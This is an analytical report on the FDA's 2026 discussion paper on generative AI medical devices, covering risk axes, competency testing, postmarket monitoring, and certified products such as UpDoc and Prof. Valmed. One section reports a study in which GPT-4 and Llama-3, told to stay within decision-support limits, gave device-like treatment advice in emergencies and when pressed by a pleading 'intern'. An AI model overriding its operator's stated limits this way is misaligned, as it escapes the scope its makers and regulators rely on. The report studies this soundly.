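The FDA first asked outside experts about these testing problems in November 2024, at the first meeting of its Digital Health Advisory Committee, which focused on devices that use generative AI. MedTech Dive reported that the agency had authorized nearly 1,000 AI devices by then, none of which used generative AI. In its paper for the meeting, the FDA warned that existing quantitative tests might not be enough. It also advised makers to consider whether adding generative AI would raise a product's risk class, according to a summary by Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate.

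The committee did not settle who should be responsible for such devices. According to RAPS, some members thought makers or health systems might be responsible, and some questioned whether the FDA should be involved at all, since it does not regulate the practice of medicine. AdvaMed, which lobbies for device makers, argued that the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the FDA to update its routes to market, as Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*.

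A second meeting, on November 6, 2025, covered generative AI devices for mental health. According to Mondaq, the FDA had by then authorized more than 1,200 AI devices, but none for mental health conditions. Experts at the meeting worried about people who turn to unregulated chatbots for support. One of them, William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University, said some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

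The discussion paper followed on August 18, 2026, with 26 questions for the public. Many in the industry had expected draft guidance, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out what evidence the agency will expect from device makers. The paper also leaves open whether the FDA could adopt these ideas under its existing legal powers. Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years after that.

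The paper applies only to software functions that are medical devices, and it does not settle which generative tools qualify. Even the number already on the market is uncertain. In September 2026, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 AI devices but no generative ones. However, Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites a language-model product that the agency cleared in December 2025. That product holds a conversation but follows a fixed protocol underneath, so the two accounts may differ only in what they count as a generative AI device.

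### The two risk axes

Under the FDA's framework, a reviewer would assess each function of a product separately. One axis is how independently the function acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes four positions on it:

- **Non-directive information**, such as a score for the risk of a future cardiovascular event.
- **Action-directing information**, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
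- **Action under a clinician's supervision**, where the software might assign a diagnosis or prescribe a drug.
- **Fully autonomous action**, where it does such things by itself.

The other axis is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Lenz compares the two axes to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The activity axis stands in for probability, because a person who oversees a function may stop a wrong output before it hurts anyone. This improves on the IMDRF grid, which mostly ranks severity, but a function's independence does not show how often it is wrong.

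In the FDA's examples, advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low because a mistake would do little harm. Advice about whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain or how to adjust a dose of long-acting insulin ranks high, even though the software only provides information. Among functions that software performs autonomously, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The framework has no numbered categories like the IMDRF's, so it is unclear whether autonomous treatment of strep would rank above or below advice about insulin.

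### Disclaimers, long conversations and users who cannot check

The difference between non-directive and action-directing information is a matter of degree. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output becomes more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or focused on an action, even if the maker avoids words such as "recommend" and "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make the output less directive either, so makers can't easily lower a product's assessed risk just by changing its wording.

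Conversations are harder to place because they can become more directive. Version E of the antibiotic tool might begin by explaining how doctors treat urinary infections. Ten messages later, given the patient's allergies and kidney function, it might tell the doctor which drug to start tonight. The FDA is therefore considering whether to assess the risk of such tools over realistic conversations rather than single replies.

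The FDA is also considering whether tools for patients are riskier than tools for clinicians, because patients may be less able to recognize a wrong answer. The same reasoning could apply to generalists who use a tool made for specialists. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA links this concern to the independent-review criterion for decision support, although the two frameworks do not match exactly.

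The agency may also rank measurement functions higher on the consequence axis, even though a measurement is non-directive, because users often cannot tell whether the number is right. A single number is about as narrow as an output can be, so the FDA would be giving a narrow output more scrutiny because it is hard to check. The choice of axis is odd, because a user's inability to check a number makes harm more likely but no more severe. The consequence axis would then reflect both the likelihood and the severity of harm.

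For tools that tell people how urgently to seek care, the FDA would count both too much urgency and too little as errors. A chatbot that sent everyone to the emergency department would never miss a heart attack, but it would cause needless care and anxiety, and people would gradually stop trusting it.

If all six antibiotic tools used generative AI and were used for patients who might have sepsis, they would all rank high for consequence, and only the activity axis would separate them. Versions A and B direct the clinician to an action. Version C does so less strongly because it leaves a choice among three drugs. Version D could be more or less directive than B depending on how the model writes, and version E could move along the axis during a single conversation. Version F acts by itself and would rank highest. As in the FDA's rules for decision support, the ranking depends more on how directive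 and autonomous a tool is than on how many outputs it can produce.

### Testing a device as if it were a clinician

The FDA suggests that makers of generative devices could test a set of competencies instead of every possible input, just as medical schools do not test students on every case they might meet in their careers. They would test the finished product as people will use it, including its instructions, safeguards and screen design, because good results for the foundation model alone would not show that the product is safe.

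The first stage is benchmarking, which means running the product through standard tests without involving patients' care. Innolitics lists ten elements from the paper, and makers would use those that suit the product's intended use and risk:

| Group | Element | Examples of what testers would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies | Too much or too little urgency, false reassurance |
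| Safety | Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation and gradual drift, without refusing proper requests |
| Safety | Expressing uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analyzing information | Follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too early |
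| Clinical proficiency | Working with numbers | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function, implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Plain language, empathy, automation bias |
| Generalizability | Robustness | Repeated runs, rewordings, long conversations |
| Generalizability | Performance across groups | Differences by dialect, literacy or demographic group |
| Agentic conduct | Planning and using tools | Noticing tool errors, waiting for human approval before irreversible steps |

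The last element applies only to agentic systems, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps. Makers would set the tests, scoring rules and pass marks in advance, and the graders would have to be independent of both the product's maker and the developer of its model. The FDA would expect an AI grader to be equally independent, which would make it harder for a maker to choose a lenient one.

A model may have seen a public benchmark's questions during training, the questions may have become too easy to separate good products from better ones, or they may not represent the patients a product will serve. According to the law firm WSGR, one option in the paper is for qualified third parties to hold secret test sets.

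The second stage, clinical confirmation, would check performance in real or realistic conditions. There are five approaches, in increasing order of rigor:

1. **Retrospective evaluation:** the maker runs the device on real inputs from past patients.
2. **Shadow deployment:** the device runs in a working clinic, but its outputs do not affect care.
3. **Standardized patient interactions:** trained actors play patients.
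4. **Clinician adjudication:** clinicians judge the device's outputs on real cases.
5. **Prospective study:** researchers follow new patients, sometimes in a randomized trial.

The FDA reasonably does not expect a prospective study for every device, but less demanding approaches would miss some of the errors that matter most in open conversation. In the British trial of chatbots with members of the public, the largest loss of accuracy came from what people did with the advice. Retrospective evaluation and shadow deployment could not detect that, because nobody acts on the device's advice in either. Using actors as patients would help, but an actor who knows the script may describe symptoms more clearly than a frightened patient. The maker of a chatbot for patients would probably need to study real users, even if each answer carried only moderate risk.

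### What counts as good enough

Free text often has no single right answer, so the FDA suggests comparing devices with clinicians. According to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), the standard could be the consensus of a qualified panel or the performance of a median clinician. These standards are very different, because a panel can discuss a case and correct its members' mistakes, while half of all clinicians perform no better than the median. Whether the clinicians are generalists or specialists could matter just as much.

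The right comparison also depends on how people use the device. If a doctor always reviews the device's advice, the FDA may want to know how well the two perform together. If patients would otherwise wait months for a specialist, the fair comparison might be with delayed care or none. Manufacturers could exploit this flexibility by comparing a mediocre chatbot with no care instead of with a specialist, which would make it look much better.

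The agency also asks how large these studies should be. Suppose clinicians and version D both give acceptable advice in 90% of cases, and D's maker has to show that D is no more than five percentage points worse. A standard design, with an 80% chance that D passes and a 2.5% chance that a device exactly five points worse would pass, needs about 565 cases in each group. If the permitted gap is two points, it needs about 3,500, so the FDA's choice of gap would have a large effect on the cost of a study.

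Average performance can also hide dangerous errors. A doctor who misremembers a drug interaction endangers their own patients, but a device can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it. A device could match the median clinician overall and still do more damage through one consistent error, so a comparison with clinicians would need separate limits on the most dangerous mistakes.

### The licensing proposals behind the idea

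The FDA took the idea of competency testing partly from researchers who want to license AI roughly the way authorities license doctors. Innolitics reports that the FDA's paper cites Patel and Blumenthal (2026), a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026), and Freyer and colleagues (2025). In a passage that Eglovitch quotes, the FDA describes two recent studies that found generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for current device rules to evaluate effectively. The studies proposed examinations, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting instead.

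The FDA's version is more modest because a device would have to demonstrate competence only for its intended use, whereas a medical license covers a huge range of conditions. The FDA would also keep the device laws that the researchers consider inadequate, and Covington sees no sign that the agency wants a separate standard of evidence for generative devices.

Some objections concern the analogy with doctors. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers and developers of foundation models, told the FDA to test performance on specific tasks and avoid broad claims of "competency", which could imply that a system has general, human-like ability. This objection is partly about wording, since the FDA would already choose tests according to intended use. But the wording could affect patients if a doctor hears that a device passed a competency assessment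 and trusts it with a question it wasn't tested on.

A medical examination also depends on assumptions that may not hold for AI. Examiners can usually expect a doctor who manages a difficult case well to manage an easier one, but Stanovsky and colleagues argued with their crash-test comparison that no theory justifies expecting this of language models. The repeated runs and rewordings in the FDA's robustness element would expose some of this uneven performance, but not failures on topics the testers left out. A doctor can also lose their license, and Digital Health Insights notes that it is unclear how an "average clinician" standard would fit with liability when a device causes harm.

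Lenz's criticism is more practical. Benchmarking and clinical confirmation look much like verification and validation, which device makers already perform, so the new names may only confuse people. More importantly, the FDA does not explain how makers should write the design requirements that determine whether a device passes. Evaluators of version D could not count failures without knowing what an acceptable treatment plan contains. Lenz says the question of how to write these requirements should arguably come before risk or assessment methods, and the difficulty of grading free text supports that view.

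Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. A test modeled on medical licensing makes that question more pressing, because American states, not the FDA, license doctors.

### Open-endedness affects the tests more than the amount of evidence

The FDA wrote in the discussion paper that methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative devices, its clearest statement that open-ended systems need different treatment. But neither of its risk axes, directiveness and consequence, measures how many outputs a device can give. Those axes would determine how much evidence makers need, while open-endedness is a reason to change how they test a device.

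For example, a version A tool for possible sepsis might need a prospective study, while a version D tool for athlete's foot might need only a retrospective evaluation. A regulator who sorted the two by open-endedness would do the reverse.

However, the method and amount of testing are not completely separate. If A and D were both for sepsis and equally directive, and the FDA wanted the same level of assurance about each, D's maker would probably still have more to test. D's written plan would need testing for plain language and dose calculations, while a yes/no answer needs little of either. This gives some support to the weaker form of the proposal, although the extra work would come from the kinds of error D can make, not from a rule that places it in a higher tier.

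Open-endedness can also affect where a tool falls on the activity axis. Version E, unlike version A, can start giving detailed instructions halfway through a conversation, so a cautious reviewer might rate it by the most directive reply it could realistically give. If the maker prevented such directive replies, version E could get a lower rating without becoming much less open-ended.

The discussion paper covers devices that use generative AI, whatever the form of their outputs. Version A would fall within its scope if it were built on a generative model, but not if it were built on an older kind of neural network, even if its answers were identical. This distinction between technologies would be a poor basis for a tier. The FDA seems to recognize this, since it emphasizes that it regulates medical devices and not generative AI as such.

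### Accepting more uncertainty before sale

The FDA is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about the benefits and risks of open-ended devices that makers cannot test thoroughly before sale, in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers might repeat the original benchmarks on a schedule and after important changes, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and check whether performance declines as patients, data or models change. The agency also asks whether AI agents could do some of this monitoring, and how to evaluate those agents.

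This trade could give open-ended systems less oversight before sale, rather than more as proposed. Because version E is harder to test, it might reach patients with less evidence than version A.

Suppose the FDA would normally want the maker of version E to test 300 cases without a failure, but accepted 60 instead. The upper bound on the failure rate would rise from about 1% to about 5%, so 10,000 conversations before the first review could include up to about 500 bad ones instead of 100. A random sample of 300 conversations would almost certainly reveal a 5% failure rate, but only after people had received bad advice. That risk may be tolerable for athlete's foot, but it is hard to justify for sepsis.

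Innolitics, which sells testing and regulatory services to device makers, strongly supports trading some premarket testing for monitoring after sale, and asked the FDA for this at the 2024 meeting. It argues that a premarket study examines one version of a device in one group of patients, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody could have predicted. This argument is persuasive for products that change often. But monitoring only works if someone recognizes the failures, and clinicians who review free text after sale will disagree about it as much as those who grade it beforehand.

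Lenz doubts that the FDA will make this trade. Earlier guidance allowed data collected after sale to answer remaining questions about some devices, but in Lenz's experience the device center has been reluctant to rely on such data. The FDA might also need new legal powers to impose stronger monitoring duties. However, it is already running a pilot called TEMPO, in which companies collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorization. MedTech Dive reports that one participant provides cognitive behavioral therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent, so the agency has shown some willingness to let an open-ended product reach patients before authorizing it.

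### Foundation models that change after authorization

A maker who builds on another company's foundation model may not control when that model changes. The developer could update the model, and version E might start giving different advice even though its maker had changed nothing. The FDA asks how makers should detect such updates and which changes need its permission. One possibility is a predetermined change control plan, in which a maker describes changes in advance and can then make them without a new submission. Hall Render points out that such plans fit generative systems poorly, because makers may not be able to specify in advance how the systems will change.

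Makers may also know little about how the developer trained and tested the model. The FDA therefore suggests voluntary *foundation model device master files*. A developer would send the agency confidential information about its model, such as the origin of the training data, known failures in health care and commitments to announce updates. With the developer's permission, any maker could refer to the file in its application without seeing the contents. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, told MedTech Dive that the FDA does something similar for drugs, where the manufacturer of a gel capsule can keep its recipe secret from the companies that use the capsule.

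A master file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to prove that its device was safe and effective. The main weakness is that the files would be voluntary. The FDA acknowledges that developers may have little incentive to disclose this information, particularly if medical products bring in only a small share of their revenue.

### Responses to the discussion paper

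By early November 2026, the FDA had received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The Chamber of Commerce supports using independence and consequence to assess risk, but objects that makers and reviewers have no consistent basis for placing a device on either axis. The FDA has explained that a disclaimer does not make an output less directive, but it has not explained what would. The Chamber wants objective criteria with worked examples from different areas of medicine, because without them, two makers could describe similar products differently.

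The Chamber also fears abrupt category lines, where a small difference in how the FDA describes a device brings a large difference in requirements. Makers would then design products to fall just below a line instead of reducing their risk. The Chamber's members would benefit from lighter requirements, but the concern is legitimate because the FDA's 2022 distinction between single answers and lists gave makers this incentive. Requirements that rose smoothly with risk would avoid the problem in theory, but the FDA still has to draw a line somewhere because a maker either has to run a prospective study or does not.

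The Chamber would refine the existing axes by looking at how an output leads to a clinical action, including how urgent the situation is and whether a qualified person reviews the output first. It therefore opposes treating every tool for patients as riskier. A tool that prepares questions for a patient's next appointment is very different from one that tells the patient to change a dose today. The Chamber did not ask for an axis based on open-endedness, though other commenters may have proposed different axes. Like directiveness, open-endedness has no agreed measure, so a device's place on either axis would be unclear.

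The AMA, which represents American doctors, also called for oversight based on risk. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing health care providers want the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices because they consider developers best placed to evaluate them. This position is relevant to the activity axis, where a clinician's supervision lowers a device's risk. Clinicians can review a device's advice without being responsible for its quality, but experiments have shown that they often miss its mistakes. The FDA would need evidence that supervision works for a particular product before treating that product as lower risk.

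Patient advocates and researchers have asked for more oversight than the paper considers. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that AI companions and chatbots need greater oversight whether or not companies market them for health. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the focus on monitoring and considers commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health. Both are concerned about products that the two-axis framework may never cover because their makers do not declare a medical purpose. Adding an axis for open-endedness would not help with those products unless the FDA also changed which software counts as a device.

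According to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026), the FDA still planned in early November to develop policy on generative devices. A government spokesperson had said in September that the discussion paper would inform future guidance. The device center's list of guidance in preparation included a document on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices.

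## Keeping an open-ended system within its declared medical use

Medical device law classifies products by their intended use, so two identical objects can have different legal status. Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching the last mile?*, give the example of a wooden stick, which is a food accessory in a popsicle but a medical device if its maker intends doctors to hold down tongues with it. The rule works well enough for a stick, which has few other uses, but a language model's use is harder to define. A product sold as a general assistant can tell someone which antibiotic to take, and a product sold for one medical task can end up performing others.

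Many makers have not sought approval. Marsfeldt and colleagues cite a September 2024 count of 1,055 customized health chatbots built on generative AI. None had approval from European, American or Australian device regulators, although 59% presented themselves as medical experts, with titles such as "Doctor" or "Therapist". Makers who do declare a medical purpose face a different problem in keeping the product within it.

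### Telling a model to follow the rules

The easiest way to limit a language model is to give it written instructions. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether GPT-4 and Llama-3 would follow instructions based on the FDA's criteria for exempt decision support. They told each model that it was a support tool in a doctor's office and that the FDA had not authorized it because it did not count as a device. The instructions said it could therefore only support a health professional's decisions, not replace or direct their judgment, and warned against giving a specific diagnosis or treatment, especially in an emergency.

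In each of five clinical settings, the researchers asked first about preventive care for a hypothetical patient and then about an emergency: cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), stroke or opioid overdose. Finally, they posed as an intern who did not know what to do and pleaded for help. They ran each sequence five times, so each model gave 25 responses to each kind of request. They then repeated the experiment after adding 48 examples of device and non-device support, copied from the FDA's guidance, to the instructions.

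The table gives the share of final responses that contained device-like advice.

| Request | GPT-4, instructions only | GPT-4, with examples | Llama-3, instructions only | Llama-3, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Intern's plea | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

The examples made no overall difference in emergencies, and the researchers rarely needed the plea to get device-like advice. The zeros for preventive care also look slightly better than they should, because in four responses Llama-3 began to give device-like advice and then replaced it with an apology. A quick reader might have seen the advice first.

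Llama-3's jump from 36% to 76% is hard to interpret because it might come from a change of model and not from the examples. *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024), an earlier version of the work, used only the May 2024 models and reported the same results for the instructions alone. The published paper also used models from October 2024, probably for the runs with examples.

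Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate. That seems generous, since they list aspirin among Llama-3's suggestions for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin is not a standard treatment for anaphylaxis or opioid overdose, and it can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding.

Emergencies are also a difficult test of whether a model follows instructions, because breaking the rule was often the better thing to do. A model that declined to tell an intern to inject epinephrine would have followed its instructions, and the patient might have died. But a maker whose exemption depends on the rule could still lose the exemption when the model breaks it. If the maker of version E, the open conversation about antibiotics, limits it to infections that can wait, a doctor may still describe a patient who is going into septic shock. The experiment suggests that a paragraph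 of instructions would not reliably stop version E from naming a drug.

The results do not show that OpenAI or Meta broke the law. The 2024 version described the responses as violating the FDA's requirements, but the published paper calls them "device-like" whether or not anyone intended or permitted that use. The published wording is more accurate because the companies did not sell these models as decision support and the FDA's guidance is not binding. Both models are more than two years old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better, but a maker would have to test that in its own product.

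### Methods that narrow the product

Developers can build limits into the software around the model instead of relying on the model to obey. At the extreme, they can do without a language model and write every reply in advance. Marsfeldt and colleagues note that a maker can then review and validate all the replies before sale, but has to write a great many scripts and still gets a stiff conversation. Most developers want something in between:

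| Method | What it limits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed protocol behind a conversation | The clinical decision | The model records a wrong fact or misstates the result |
| Retrieval from a closed library | The sources | The model uses the wrong passage or misapplies the right one |
| Structured answers | The range of possible recommendations | A permitted answer is wrong for this patient |
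| Refusal outside the intended use | The topics | The product answers some requests it should refuse and refuses some it should answer |

With *structured answers*, the model fills in a form instead of writing freely. The maker of version D, the free-text treatment plan, could require it to choose a drug, dose, route and duration from fixed lists. If the lists allow only sensible combinations, version D could not give an invented drug or a dose ten times too high. It could still choose penicillin for a patient with a penicillin allergy. The maker could add a rule that checks the allergy list, but the rule would miss an allergy that nobody had entered. The form also leaves no room to advise a referral or to explain when to stop the drug. A comment box would make room for both, but it would bring back free text.

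*Refusal* depends on recognizing which requests are out of scope. Suppose doctors have 10,000 conversations with version E, and 200 of them concern possible sepsis, which its intended use excludes. A filter that catches 95% of the 200 would block 190 and miss 10. If it also wrongly blocked 3% of the other 9,800, it would refuse 294 proper requests, so most of its refusals would be mistakes. Doctors might learn to reword a question until version E answered. A stricter filter would let fewer dangerous requests through but give doctors more reason to work around it.

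Refusal can itself also be unsafe. A doctor who asks about sepsis needs to hear that the case is urgent and outside the product's scope, not just that the product cannot help.

### UpDoc and the fixed protocol

UpDoc is an app that converses with adults with type 2 diabetes and follows a fixed protocol to help them adjust their insulin. The FDA (2025) cleared it on December 23, 2025, as a Class II device in the product category for drug dose calculators. Its maker used the 510(k) route and compared it with d-Nav, an older insulin calculator.

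A clinician first chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose target and the rules for changing the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, insulin taken and symptoms by keypad, voice or chat. The software applies the clinician's rules to calculate the next dose. By default, it cannot change a dose by more than 20% at a time. If the patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

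Conversation was one of UpDoc's main differences from d-Nav, which takes typed entries, but it did not require UpDoc to take the De Novo route for new types of device. For the submission, the company tested the software, its cybersecurity and whether patients and clinicians could use it safely, but did no clinical testing. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) suggests that the FDA accepted this approach because the use was narrow and the risks well controlled. The company's founders had earlier run a randomized trial of a voice-based system for insulin at Stanford, but the clearance was not based on it.

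The FDA also approved a predetermined change control plan, which lets the company add languages, insulin products and ways of entering data, according to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. The dosing logic must remain deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose. The plan partly answers the worry that makers cannot specify in advance how a generative system will change. UpDoc's maker could do so because the dosing logic, the part that matters most, is not generative.

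This design should prevent the language model from inventing a dose during the calculation. The main remaining risk, as Innolitics points out, is that the model will extract the wrong facts from what the patient says. Suppose a patient's target range is 80 to 130 mg/dL and the patient reports a fasting reading of 115, but the software records 150. The dose should not change at 115, but the recorded 150 could contribute to a higher dose even though the calculator applies its rule correctly. One such mistake might not matter if the software averages several readings, but a repeated one would.

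The safety lock has a similar weakness, since it works only if the software recognizes that a patient who feels "a bit wobbly" is reporting a symptom. Asking patients to confirm each entry on the screen would catch some of these errors, though tired people confirm things without reading them. A cautious clinician would most want to see the error rate for spoken or chat entries, but the FDA's public documents don't give one.

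### Has the FDA authorized a generative AI device?

UpDoc (2026) announced in June that it had FDA clearance for the first software as a medical device to use "patient-facing large language models". But the government spokesperson said in September that the FDA had authorized no generative devices. The MedTech Dive article that reported this statement also quotes UpDoc's chief executive but does not address the discrepancy.

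The FDA's two public documents on UpDoc mention a "Conversation Service" but not a language model. Innolitics at first said the June announcement might concern a newer clearance. Two law firms connect the announcement to the December clearance, McGuireWoods in a client alert and Steptoe in a short commentary, *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*. Steptoe describes a locked dosing algorithm with a language model handling the conversation.

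The FDA probably does not count UpDoc as a generative AI device because a fixed algorithm performs the medical function that the agency reviewed. That is defensible but unhelpful to patients, who may want to know whether they are talking to a generative model as well as whether one sets their dose. The public record does not identify the model or its version, so outsiders cannot check either account in detail.

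The company's announcement is also much broader than the clearance, which covers insulin instructions for type 2 diabetes. The company describes software that starts follow-up tests and coordinates with care teams, and says clinicians will be able to deploy agents that "complete tasks autonomously on their behalf". Some of these functions may not need clearance, but a hospital could easily assume that the FDA had examined the whole platform.

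MedTech Dive went further than the spokesperson and reported that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. This is wrong if it covers Europe as well as the United States, because a European product built on a language model has had a device certificate since 2025.

### Prof. Valmed and the closed library

That product is Prof. Valmed, which helps doctors with diagnosis and treatment. VDE (2025), a German technology association, announced in April 2025 that a notified body had certified Prof. Valmed in Class IIb. VDE's health experts had worked with the company on the product, so VDE is not a disinterested source. heise online's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device* also reported the certification. Under the EU's guidance on Rule 11, version D would also fall in Class IIb if it covered critical cases.

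Marsfeldt and colleagues describe Prof. Valmed as an example of *retrieval-augmented generation*. In this method, software searches a library of approved documents for relevant passages, and a language model may then match, summarize or reword them. Readers can trace an answer to its source, which makes it easier for the maker to document how the product works. The maker still has to show that the software finds the right passages.

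T-Systems' *Certified AI supports physicians in diagnosis and treatment*, a business partner's account, quotes Prof. Valmed's chief executive, Vera Roedel, as saying that the product considers patient records and clinical context and supports every recommendation with references. Prof. Valmed handles a wide range of clinical questions but restricts the evidence it uses to answer them, whereas UpDoc is limited to one kind of decision for one disease.

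A closed library makes invented references less likely, but it does not ensure that an answer follows from the passage beside it. The tests of quotations from four American guidelines showed how often a model with the right document still fails to support every detail of a claim. A model might also apply an adult dose to a child, or leave out an exception for kidney disease. If the library has no answer, the product has to detect that and tell the user, so retrieval depends partly on refusal.

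Even so, retrieval seems to have made certification more feasible. Marsfeldt and colleagues knew of no purely generative model with a classification under the EU's device law. The law does not forbid such a model, but its maker would have to show consistent safety and performance for answers that nobody can review in advance.

### How design choices change a chatbot's status in Europe

Marsfeldt and colleagues examined a chatbot that would answer health questions from people recovering from a stroke, collect reports on their recovery and encourage them to follow medical advice. Two design researchers identified ten design questions and several possible answers to each, then judged how each answer would affect the chatbot's status under EU law. Four legal scholars reviewed their judgments over three rounds until everyone agreed, and a stroke clinician checked the result.

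Small changes in wording or setting could move the chatbot into device law:

| Design question | Less likely to be a device | More likely to be a device |
|---|---|---|
| Who is it for? | Tells the general public that a daily walk is good for them | Tells stroke survivors that a daily walk will help them recover movement |
| How directly does it guide action? | Explains that a drooping face can be a sign of stroke | Assesses a user's drooping face and advises emergency care |
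| How does it use the patient's record? | Reports that the record lists a drug for noon | Tells the patient that taking the drug in the morning is wrong |
| What happens to recovery reports? | Sends them to a registry for research | Interprets them for the patient's doctor |

A chatbot in either column can draw on the same medical knowledge and produce answers of the same length. The columns differ in the chatbot's purpose and in how directive it is. How a chatbot generates its answers does not decide whether it is a device, although it strongly affects how hard compliance will be once it is one.

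Free-text input makes it harder to keep a health chatbot within its declared use. A user may mention a stroke or a medication without being asked, and the maker can foresee that. The chatbot's status may not change if it ignores the information, but using it to tailor advice can point to a medical purpose. A maker who wants to stay outside device law therefore has to prevent the model from using that information, which is difficult to guarantee and sometimes bad for the user.

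Marsfeldt and colleagues think an occasional stray answer does not turn a chatbot into a medical device, because authorities assess the chatbot's overall purpose. Repeated answers outside that purpose, however, may lead authorities to conclude that the maker described the product wrongly. On this view, the behavior Weissman and colleagues found would matter if it happened regularly in a finished product, though there is no fixed threshold for how often.

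Their analysis also reveals a perverse incentive. Suppose the chatbot asks about thoughts of self-harm only to collect statistics for a registry, so it is not a device. If a patient reports such thoughts and the chatbot does nothing, the maker may be liable for foreseeable harm. If it automatically alerts a clinician, it becomes a device, probably in Class IIb. Showing a crisis line number generally avoids device status, so a maker may choose that even when an alert would protect patients better.

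These are expert judgments about hypothetical designs, not decisions by regulators or courts. The researchers warn that authorities may interpret the law differently and that the analysis is not a guide to compliance. But legal scholars agreed on most of the substance, which suggests that at least people who know the law well can use the distinctions.

### Whether to allow a broader intended use

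Some researchers think the problem is the requirement for a narrow intended use. Weissman and colleagues suggest that regulators may need a way to authorize "generalized" decision support that is not tied to particular conditions. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* identifies a related difficulty in Europe, where makers must define, estimate, reduce and monitor their device's risks. It argues that a language model's general capabilities conflict with this approach even after a developer has adapted the model to one medical task.

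A broader statement of intended use could be more honest, because the maker of version E may write that it is for uncomplicated urinary infections while knowing that doctors will ask about pneumonia. According to Mondaq, experts at the FDA's advisory meeting in November 2025 raised this problem, calling it "scope creep", when they discussed a hypothetical language-model therapist for depression. If the maker had to declare the uses it can foresee, the regulator could demand evidence for them.

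The danger is that a broad statement of medical use lets a maker sell a product for many uses after testing it on only a few. Weissman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the best way to assess the safety and effectiveness of such a system. One option they mention is to authorize the firm instead of each device. A company with excellent procedures can still release a bad model, however, and they concede that this option offers uncertain guarantees.

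A maker could instead define the topics broadly and the product's authority narrowly. Version E's statement might cover all common infections in adults and allow the software to summarize guidelines and compare options, but not to choose a drug or advise on sepsis. Marsfeldt and colleagues similarly advise designers to define the greatest clinical authority that a chatbot may exercise. Evaluators would still need to test many topics, but they would have definite limits and could test whether version E crosses them in long conversations.

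Prof. Valmed's certification is some evidence that Europe can accommodate a broad intended use without a new route to market. It is less informative about whether the current evidence requirements are adequate for such a use.

### Consumer chatbots that give health advice

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Users can upload their health records, and the company offers to help them understand test results and prepare for appointments. It says the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

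In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that this disclaimer does not keep the product outside American device law, since a product's design can also show its maker's intent. They expect people to use ChatGPT Health to avoid paying for a doctor's visit about a cough or a blemish. If OpenAI has not built barriers against this, they consider that a design choice and therefore evidence of intended use.

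A disclaimer does not settle whether a product is a medical device, but a lack of barriers to medical use is weak evidence on its own. Search engines also let people look up a blemish, and hardly anyone thinks that makes them medical devices. The features OpenAI built are better evidence. Explaining what a cholesterol test measures is general education, whereas using someone's records to tell them what probably caused their symptoms looks much more like diagnosis. If ChatGPT Health has a function intended for that, the exemption for decision support would not apply, because it covers only software for health professionals.

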